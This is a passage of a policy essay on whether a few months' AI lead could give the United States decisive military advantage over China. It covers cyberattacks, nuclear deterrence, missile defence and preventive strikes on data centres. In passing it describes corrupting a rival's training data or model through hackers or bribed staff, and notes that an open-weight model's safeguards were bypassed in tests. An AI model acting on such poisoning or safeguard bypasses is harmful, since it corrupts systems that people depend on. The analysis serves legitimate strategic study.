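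AISI's simulations begin after the attacker has got into the network. Nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately included a way through. A model that succeeds can break into small, badly defended networks, but that is far from showing that it could break into a Chinese missile brigade's networks.

Armed forces often keep their most important computers on *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the internet. Weisiger thinks that even an AGI would have no reliable way across an air gap. Attackers have sometimes crossed one, though. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on USB drives, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. But it took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the machines and went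 on enriching uranium. AI could write such a worm much faster, but the attackers would still have to wait for an engineer to plug in the infected drive.

Even on connected networks, attackers usually prepare for a long time. In December 2023, Russian hackers knocked out Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service for days. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May, which is longer than a six-month lead. AI would shorten the time spent reading code and exploring networks.

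The leading country might also have broken into its rival's networks years earlier. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had been inside some US infrastructure networks for at least five years. If American spies have similar access to Chinese military networks, a new AI model could use it from its first day. This makes it more plausible that a lead of a few months could be decisive, though the advantage would then depend on a long espionage campaign as well as on the AI lead.

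Disabling every target is harder still. If an attack has a 90% chance of disabling each of 100 air-defence batteries, and the outcomes are independent, about ten batteries will keep working. The chance of disabling all 100 is about one in 38,000. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because batteries of the same type run the same software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a deliberate attack on a shared program could be as widespread. But if the attack depends on one shared flaw, fixing that flaw beforehand could protect all the batteries.

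The damage may also be brief. When hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, workers restored it within six hours by operating the switches manually. A cyberattack usually leaves missiles, tanks and crews intact. It also reveals the defenders' vulnerabilities to them, so the attacker may not be able to repeat it.

### Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine

About an hour before Russian troops invaded in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. But Ukrainian commanders had other ways to communicate, and Starlink terminals began to arrive within days. The 2023 cyberattack on Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, had little effect on the army, which had its own communications.

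Weisiger points out that Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal and never managed to disable Ukrainian society as a whole. This is good evidence that skilled human hackers can't easily win a war against a prepared country. But Ukraine was unusually well prepared, because it had dealt with Russian hacking for eight years and got a lot of help from Western technology companies. Russia also expected a quick victory and may have wanted to keep some networks for its own use.

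Russia also did not have superintelligence. AI could make a much bigger difference in the next war if Russia's hackers were limited mainly by their ability to find security flaws. It would help less if the main obstacles were Ukraine's backup communications and quick repairs.

### Repairing software with the same AI

The country in front can use its lead to fix its own software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

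Other repairs went more slowly. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it had told the maintainers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and that they had patched 75. That count probably missed some patches, and it came early in the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

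Many of these repairs protect the rival too. Anyone can install a corrected version of Linux, and Kylin, an operating system that began at a Chinese military university, is built on Linux. A government that wants to attack through a Linux flaw therefore has to keep the flaw secret, which leaves its own Linux computers exposed to anyone else who finds it. Someone else probably will find it when Chinese models are only four months behind.

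AI could also help prove that software is free of some kinds of flaw. Programmers can write a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and a computer can check every step. Writing these proofs has been extremely slow for people. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI that can solve famous mathematical problems may be able to write them much faster.

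A correct proof about a program holds however intelligent the attacker is. If no input can make the program misuse its memory, a superintelligence can't find one that does. But each proof covers only a stated property under stated conditions, such as inputs up to a certain size. An attacker could look for flaws outside those conditions or in the hardware, or trick someone into giving up a password. And a modern military runs far more software than anyone has verified this way.

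### Could a defender with older AI keep up?

Supporters of the months claim can reply that an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender has to fix nearly all of them. If a military network has 1,000 exploitable flaws and the defender's older AI finds and fixes 95% of them, 50 remain. If the attacker's newer AI finds just a tenth of those, it still has five ways in. An AI far better than Mythos Preview might also find kinds of flaw that the older model couldn't recognise.

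Militaries are also slow to patch software. A radar or a ship's engine controller may run old software that technicians can update only during maintenance, and engineers have to check that a patch won't disable the equipment. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a security specialist similarly says that owners monitor civilian control systems and building equipment less closely than office computers and patch them less often.

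Some American weapons have proved easy to hack in tests. GAO reported in 2018 that two testers broke into one weapon system in an hour and took full control of it within a day. In another case, the Pentagon had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. Chinese weapons may be no better protected, but there is little public evidence either way.

Patching alone probably would not protect the follower, but good defenders assume that some attacks will get through, so they also split up their networks, watch for unusual activity and keep spare equipment switched off. An army that fears a superhuman hacker can also disconnect more of its computers, send orders by courier and let each battery fire on its own authority. It would still be able to fight, though less effectively, and it might shoot down some of its own aircraft.

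Widespread access to powerful hacking models hasn't yet produced a visible disaster. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, found no serious attacks publicly tied to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released its weights, even though Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in at least 64% of their simulated tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because government hackers would try to stay hidden and a month is a short time to prepare a major attack.

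### What a few months would buy

A four-month lead in hacking would most reliably give the United States information. It could probably read far more Chinese military plans and messages, and copy weapon designs. Spying can work even if only some break-ins succeed, and the stolen information stays useful after the lead ends. American hackers could also keep hidden ways back into Chinese networks, at least until China had AI good enough to find them.

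The most dangerous use of a cyberattack would be to open a conventional attack. If hackers disabled the radars along a stretch of Chinese coast for 12 hours, existing American missiles could destroy many of them before they came back on. In a short fight over Taiwan, losing those radars could decide who controlled the air in the first few days.

A cyberattack would work only with missiles, aircraft and crews already in place, so the AI lead would add to forces the country had spent years building. The attackers also couldn't rehearse against the real Chinese network without risking discovery, so they wouldn't know whether 50% or 95% of the radars would fail. A president might accept that uncertainty in a regional war that had already begun, but it would be much harder to accept in a surprise attack meant to disarm China, because China's nuclear forces might be among the systems that kept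 working.

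## Would the advantage hold against nuclear weapons?

A lead of a few months would probably not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. China could destroy American cities with only a few surviving missiles, so the United States would have to eliminate nearly all of China's missiles at once. In the most detailed case that AI could make this possible, the capability arrives in the mid-2030s, after two to five years of building.

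### Why a few surviving missiles are enough

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now a nuclear-armed country can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon compares contests between ordinary powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. Contests between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one fighting for influence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States struggles to get Russia to do what it wants.

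Better drones and hackers would make the leading country stronger in a conventional war. To dictate terms to China, it would also have to eliminate China's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. An attempt that nearly succeeded could still be a disaster. Sinking 95% of an enemy fleet wins a naval battle, but if the leading country destroyed 95% of 300 nuclear missiles, it would still have the other 15 coming towards it.

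Some strategists think this standard is too strict. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy describes a school of thought, long influential in the US government, that favours "damage limitation". Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a country that can limit its losses can make more believable threats. They have a point, especially about a war that is already turning nuclear. But an American president would still have to be willing to lose a couple of cities, and it is hard to think of a peacetime dispute with China in which a president would accept that.

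### Finding the weapons

Winter-Levy and his co-author, Nikita Lalwani, identify three ways to remove a second-strike capability: destroy the weapons, stop the launch orders, or shoot the missiles down. People who take superweapons seriously list much the same methods. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, imagine a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, AI that locates every mobile launcher, and a missile shield.

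Missile silos don't move, so an attacker already knows where they are. Submarines are the hardest to find, because they are quiet and seawater blocks radar. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither crew detected the other. Even if AI led to much better sensors, the leading country would have to deploy them across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters that its rival patrols. It would also have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

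Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which AI would be more help in finding. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at picking out a known type of vehicle. The trucks' crews can respond by hiding under nets and bridges, setting up decoys or driving faster. If a satellite loses sight of a truck and a missile arrives half an hour later, a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is four times as large, though hills and a lack of roads would reduce it in both cases.

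A surprise attack in peacetime would face fewer hidden targets. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. China could quickly send its launchers out, and would have good reason to if a rival were on the verge of superintelligence.

### Blocking the order to fire

Command systems may also be hard to disable, although an attacker with superhuman hacking skills could try to disrupt them without finding any submarines. The American system has more than 150 separate parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some bunkers in the United States, Russia and China are at least 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

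Fearon expects any disruption to communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the orders got through. Cutting communications could even cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The letter may order the commander to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

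### Shooting the missiles down

With a good enough missile defence, the leader wouldn't have to destroy every weapon on the ground. Today's defences are far from good enough. A long-range missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and takes less than half an hour to fly between Russia or China and the United States. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Assuming each interceptor's chance of hitting is independent of the others, it would have a 96% chance of stopping any one warhead and about a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

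Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. Attackers can also add cheap decoys, and a defender that can't tell them from real warheads will waste interceptors on them.

### The case that AI could succeed

Amodei, the company leader who has argued most prominently for an AI advantage, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he is "not totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold against a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that these things may be impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it. He wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents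 more secure, but warns that nobody knows which defences would work.

His argument gives the country that is behind a good reason to worry, but gives the country in front a much weaker reason to attack. A 10% chance that its deterrent would fail should alarm China, but it would also mean that an American attack had a 90% chance of bringing nuclear retaliation.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender has to spend $10 to counter every $1 the attacker spends, so the attacker can always afford to build more.

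AI could reverse the ratio by automating the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware so expensive. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and the rival's missile still cost $1 million, each dollar spent on missile defence would offset $10 spent on missiles. The leader could also afford dense networks of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and trucks. Pimpale expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

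However, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. To reach the prices in his example, the interceptor's cost would have to fall a hundredfold while the rival's costs stayed the same.

| What happens to costs | Interceptor | Rival's missile | Defence spending needed per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
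| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| Both countries' costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

The last row is a serious problem for a country with a short lead. A country six months behind would soon have AI that made its missiles cheaper too, and the old ratio would return.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, Pimpale found that research and development made up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend the remaining 31–51% on making and launching rockets, so costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce those remaining costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues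 that many of those costs also include office work, some of it in the price of parts. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, though its components may be worth only a few thousand. This makes a tenfold cut plausible in mass production. A hundredfold cut would probably require robots as well.

### Years of building

In his longer article, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm its rival. He puts the current American lead at about seven months, less than a third of his shortest estimate. He doesn't claim that seven months would be enough, and he says a smaller lead would make the task harder.

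Construction would take most of the time. His missile shield includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States would have to launch about 137 a day to put them there in two years, or about 550 a day to do it in six months, and China would see every rocket.

These estimates assume AI that works like a fast, tireless colleague, not necessarily superintelligence. A superintelligence might find a cheaper design that needed far fewer interceptors. The leading country would still have to build and launch them, and believe that they worked.

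### Nearly perfect is not enough

Suppose China has ten hidden launchers and the United States has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the strikes succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives. To cut that to 1%, the United States would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. The table shows the chance that at least one launcher survives.

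| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

China could make the attacker's task ten times harder by increasing its launchers from ten to a hundred. That would be expensive but wouldn't require AI.

Missile defence would help the attacker a great deal. If each launcher carried one warhead and the defence stopped 90% of the warheads that survived the attack, the chance that at least one warhead from ten launchers got through would fall from 40% to about 5%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require stopping 98%. For this reason, Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes a disarming attack workable.

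The outcomes for different launchers would probably be linked, as in a cyberattack on air-defence batteries. If the same AI picks all the targets, it might get all of them right, so the risk that at least one launcher survives could be well below 40%. But a decoy or false signal that fooled it once could fool it every time, and then most of the launchers would survive.

The leading country would also need to know how reliable its weapons were. To be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, or 16 a day for six months. They could run some of these tests on individual missiles and sensors, but they couldn't rehearse against real Chinese submarines, launchers and command networks all at once, because the rehearsal would look like the start of a nuclear war. Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine telling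 the president that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that any progress towards a disarming strike would drive the rival to find countermeasures, and that many are available. The rival could isolate its command networks more strictly, build decoys, or keep bombers in the air. If missile submarines became easy to find in the ocean, the big nuclear powers could move them into large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy navies can't follow. If missile defence became nearly perfect, they could deliver nuclear weapons in some other way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles and couldn't be stopped by any missile shield.

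AI would help the defender hide as well. Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound of a missile submarine, so an attacker would end up tracking dozens of decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make it harder to see what is happening on a battlefield. Geist also thinks it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy agrees with much of Geist's analysis but isn't sure he would go that far.

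Fearon makes one large exception. He doesn't know what a country could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He considers such powers fanciful and adds that, if AI had them, nuclear weapons might be one of the country's smaller problems.

His reply is weakest on time. Poseidon is partly a response to American missile defence, and Russia was still developing it more than 20 years after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting such defences. A rival couldn't build a new submarine fleet in six months either. But it wouldn't have to match the leader's project, because the attacker needs every part of its plan to work together and the rival only has to spoil one. Nets, decoys and faster driving are cheap, and a government can send its launchers out of their garrisons within days.

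### A secret window

The most worrying short-term possibility is that American AI suddenly becomes much better at analysing the data that American satellites already collect. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals would notice sensors filling the ocean, but might not notice this. For a few months, the United States might know where most of China's mobile launchers were while China still believed they were hidden. A lead of months could matter here because the United States already has the satellites and the missiles.

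A lead of a few months would still be far from enough to disarm a nuclear power. Better analysis of satellite images might find missile trucks but not submarines, and an attack would need to find both. The United States had a similar advantage during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale describes a secret government study from 1983 which found that, under generous assumptions, new American missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States never attempted such an attack, just as it had not used its earlier monopoly on the atomic bomb to attack the Soviet Union.

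### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, it argues, the race is extremely dangerous whoever wins, because nuclear powers will take desperate risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

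The winner could still gain a lot in the first case. Countries rarely threaten nuclear war over distant conflicts, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win them. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop China expanding in the South China Sea. Amodei adds that an attacker with a drone swarm might gamble that a nuclear power wouldn't use its weapons, since a swarm could conquer a country without doing anything as shocking as a nuclear attack. The winner would have a military advantage in such cases, but it would have to avoid attacking anything its rival would fight a nuclear war to protect.

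In the second case, a frightened government could let junior officers launch nuclear weapons, or set the weapons to fire automatically if its leaders were killed. *Against racing to AGI* warns that nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less sure of their second strike to be more likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed.

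The two cases can overlap. A government might take these risks because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail, so the race could cause a nuclear accident even if deterrence survived. The dilemma also leaves open whether an AI lead could be decisive. If deterrence did fail, the winner might well dominate, and Amodei would say this is why democracies have to win. But a government that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act before the leader was ready.

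## What would the rival and the leader do while the lead lasted?

While the United States tried to turn its AI lead into decisive military superiority, China could put its nuclear forces on higher alert, sabotage American AI projects, attack data centres or seek a deal. Some of these steps would take only days. The United States would also have to divide its few months between making its AI safe and building weapons with it.

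Aschenbrenner accepts part of this. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. He explains in a footnote that each side will want to disable the other's AI data centres before the other can use superintelligence to produce something like drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defence. He hopes the United States will be so clearly ahead that China accepts a deal instead, but a lead of a few months may not make a country look like the certain winner.

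### When an attack would pay

Pruet and colleagues imagine a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI brings its benefits gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because a war would hurt it more than staying behind. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may look worse than war. They add that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to develop a response.

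A simple model makes the comparison clearer. An attack pays when:

fall in the chance of domination × loss from domination > cost of attacking

Suppose China's leaders think there is a 60% chance that the United States will dominate them if they wait, and a 20% chance if they attack. If domination would end their government and their country's independence, they might count it as a loss of 100. Attacking would then reduce their expected loss by 40, so they would be better off attacking if the attack itself did them less harm than that. If they expect domination to mean only losing some disputes over trade and islands, a loss of 10, attacking would reduce their expected loss by only 4.

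| China's beliefs | Chance of domination if it waits | Chance if it attacks | Loss from domination | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead will be decisive | 60% | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| The lead will be useful but limited | 60% | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| An attack would barely slow the leader | 60% | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| A decisive lead is doubtful | 12.5% | 4% | 100 | about 8 |

The last row uses three doubts from *Demonstrating Restraint*. China might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Moderate doubt about each claim can therefore be enough to keep a frightened government from attacking.

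The more decisive a lead seems, the more likely the rival is to respond. If an American official persuades Congress that a six-month lead would be decisive, Beijing may believe it too and act.

The downsides of attacking include the risk of nuclear war. If China counts nuclear war as a loss of 200, the attack in the first row makes sense only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 20 percentage points, even if it has no other downside. A government might take a risk that large. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues cite that crisis as a reason to think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

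A short lead is also easier to erase. China could cancel a six-month lead by setting American AI back six months, and a ruined training run might account for three or four months of that delay. But China would also expect to catch up soon without attacking, so it would have good reason to wait unless it believed that those six months would be decisive.

### Putting missiles on alert

China could respond first by adjusting its own nuclear forces, which would not require acting on American territory. Building more warheads would be too slow to counter a lead of a few months. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile to grow from about 600 warheads in 2024 to more than 1,000 by 2030, an average of a little over 30 every six months.

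Changing the launch procedure would be much quicker. China could order its forces to fire as soon as radars and satellites report an attack, before the first American missile lands. An American strike might then hit empty silos. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the report was false.

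Human judgement takes time, which a country that feared a sudden American strike might think it didn't have. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They also warn that an adversary could manipulate the AI making those decisions.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a country made a bid for domination, its rivals would disable its AI projects. Ideally, this threat would deter any country from trying. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

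A rival would start by spying, and an unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office chat program might be enough to let it in. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model itself, so that the model performed worse than expected. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the company might not realise anyone had interfered. If this failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

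Data centres are hard to protect from all this. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary data centre takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten, so the United States would have to start building years before its lead began.

They think such attacks would be easy enough to make a secure monopoly on superintelligence unrealistic. A secret American project in the desert would be visible to satellites, and China "would not sit idle" while the United States prepared to dictate terms. To keep the stalemate from turning into a war, they want governments to make clear which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect the most worrying projects.

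In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Spies would rarely know enough about the other side's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a misunderstanding could start a war.

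The lack of a clear trigger is a serious problem. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only estimate the company's speed-up as a factor of between 1.1 and 2.9. Chinese spies would probably know less, and their government would have to decide whether the speed-up justified a war.

His point about the number of targets is less convincing for a short lead, because China would need only to delay the leading project by months. Destroying a few of the largest data centres might do that. But China would have to act before training finished. After that, the company could copy the model to other data centres, and bombing the building where it was trained would achieve much less.

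Besides hacking and bombing, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes a third option in a footnote, a nuclear explosion high above the sea near the opponent's coast. The pulse of radiation would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. A losing side might gamble that its opponent would respond in the same way instead of destroying cities. It would be a terrible gamble, because American commanders would see a nuclear missile coming and wouldn't know at what height it would explode.

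### How likely is a preventive attack?

Experts differ widely on how likely a rival would be to launch a preventive attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and RAND's Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash argue that the danger depends on several variables, so a large expected shift in power does not automatically lead to war.

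Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing also give China a reason to attack, though they don't estimate how likely an attack is. If superintelligence will overcome nuclear deterrence, and governments understand this, China has to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. Better security around the project would also make force more attractive to China, which could otherwise keep up by stealing the research.

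They see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely to work. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for either side to take much care over safety. They also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked. War games are weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players' decisions don't put lives at risk.

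Rendall and colleagues give several reasons an attack might not happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless software development. But they expect the danger of an attack to rise sharply if it becomes clear that the other side's AI is going through an intelligence explosion.

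Taiwan could make things worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner compares this to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. A blockade that cut off those chips would slow American AI over the following years, but it would do little to cancel a lead of a few months because existing data centres would keep running. It could still start a war in which the United States tried to use that lead.

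Two RAND proposals aim to make an attack less worthwhile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, however it goes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Mazarr wants data centres to be dispersed, hidden and backed up, along with promises not to attack the other side's AI. He points out that the sabotage proposal depends on both sides being able to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

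Both proposals address the United States, but China could follow the same plan. It would have to keep enough of its forces and computers working until its own AI caught up with the best American AI. That is much easier to do for six months than for three years.

### Would China notice in time?

The supporters' best answer is that China may not know it is in danger until it is too late. Katzke and Futerman think China would probably notice, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, a lot of electricity, vast numbers of chips and many well-known researchers. But Pruet and colleagues point out that discoveries made inside a data centre may be essentially impossible for a rival to see from outside.

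Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether the model inside has recently become able to find submarines. Planes and missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities, as Rendall and colleagues note, so the leader and the rival may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win a war. Kreps and colleagues debate whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

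For now, China can learn a great deal from what American companies publish. For example, its intelligence services could read in a securities filing that Anthropic had met its own threshold for accelerated progress.

The American government could impose secrecy, but a halt in publication can also alert a rival. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

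A very fast takeoff would leave China less time to find out, decide and act. If American AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, Chinese leaders might still be arguing about the first intelligence reports when the takeoff ended. This scenario best supports the claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive. But most physical preparations would take longer than a few weeks and be easier to see. Large-scale drone production, for example, would probably alert China before the drones were ready, though a cyberattack could come without such warning.

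### What China seems to want

China has shown little public sign of trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States, and they add that China might feel forced to join one if the story takes hold. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not expect a sudden, profound disadvantage. They also thought that using AI throughout the economy mattered as much as having the best model, and that free, downloadable models would bring China influence abroad.

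This evidence gives the argument for a decisive lead some support, because the argument works best against a rival that thinks the race will be slow. Such a government is unlikely to attack early, and it may delay preparing its defences.

But public statements are a limited guide to what a secretive government is planning, and its views could change within weeks of a frightening demonstration. The hacking models of 2026, which came out after Mazarr wrote his essay, alarmed China's minister of state security. Chinese officials can also read what Americans say about their aims. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991".

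### The deal with the loser

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win decisively. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. He wants the offer partly to prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the American project.

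A deal is hard to time. China has little reason to accept a loser's terms before the result is clear, and afterward it has to trust a country that will soon be able to break its promise without punishment.

*Demonstrating Restraint* explains why that trust would be hard to earn. A penalty that seems large today might not restrain a country that had become vastly richer and stronger through AI. A sincere president could also leave office, or become more ambitious as domination came within reach. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. The United States could make its promise more believable by giving up some of its ability to threaten China, for example by building its AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, but China would need a way to check that it had done so.

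A short lead makes the promise easier to keep. If China expects to catch up in six months, the United States has to keep its promise for only that long. The promise would matter much more if the United States could use those months to prevent China from ever catching up.

The two countries could also agree earlier that neither would build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks such a treaty would be unstable, since a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead in months. In the mathematical model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), inspections slow the race while the technology is under development but cause instability near the end, when one side might suddenly break out.

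Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They call the race a *trust dilemma*, meaning that each country would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, so even fairly unreliable inspections might give each country enough confidence to hold back.

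These illustrative numbers assume that winning the race alone is much worse than having no race. If the winner got 15 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This is called a *prisoner's dilemma*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from one in which both countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or a first strike makes things worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers, such as losing control of AI. The argument over a treaty therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks its own victory would be.

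### Using the lead to slow China down

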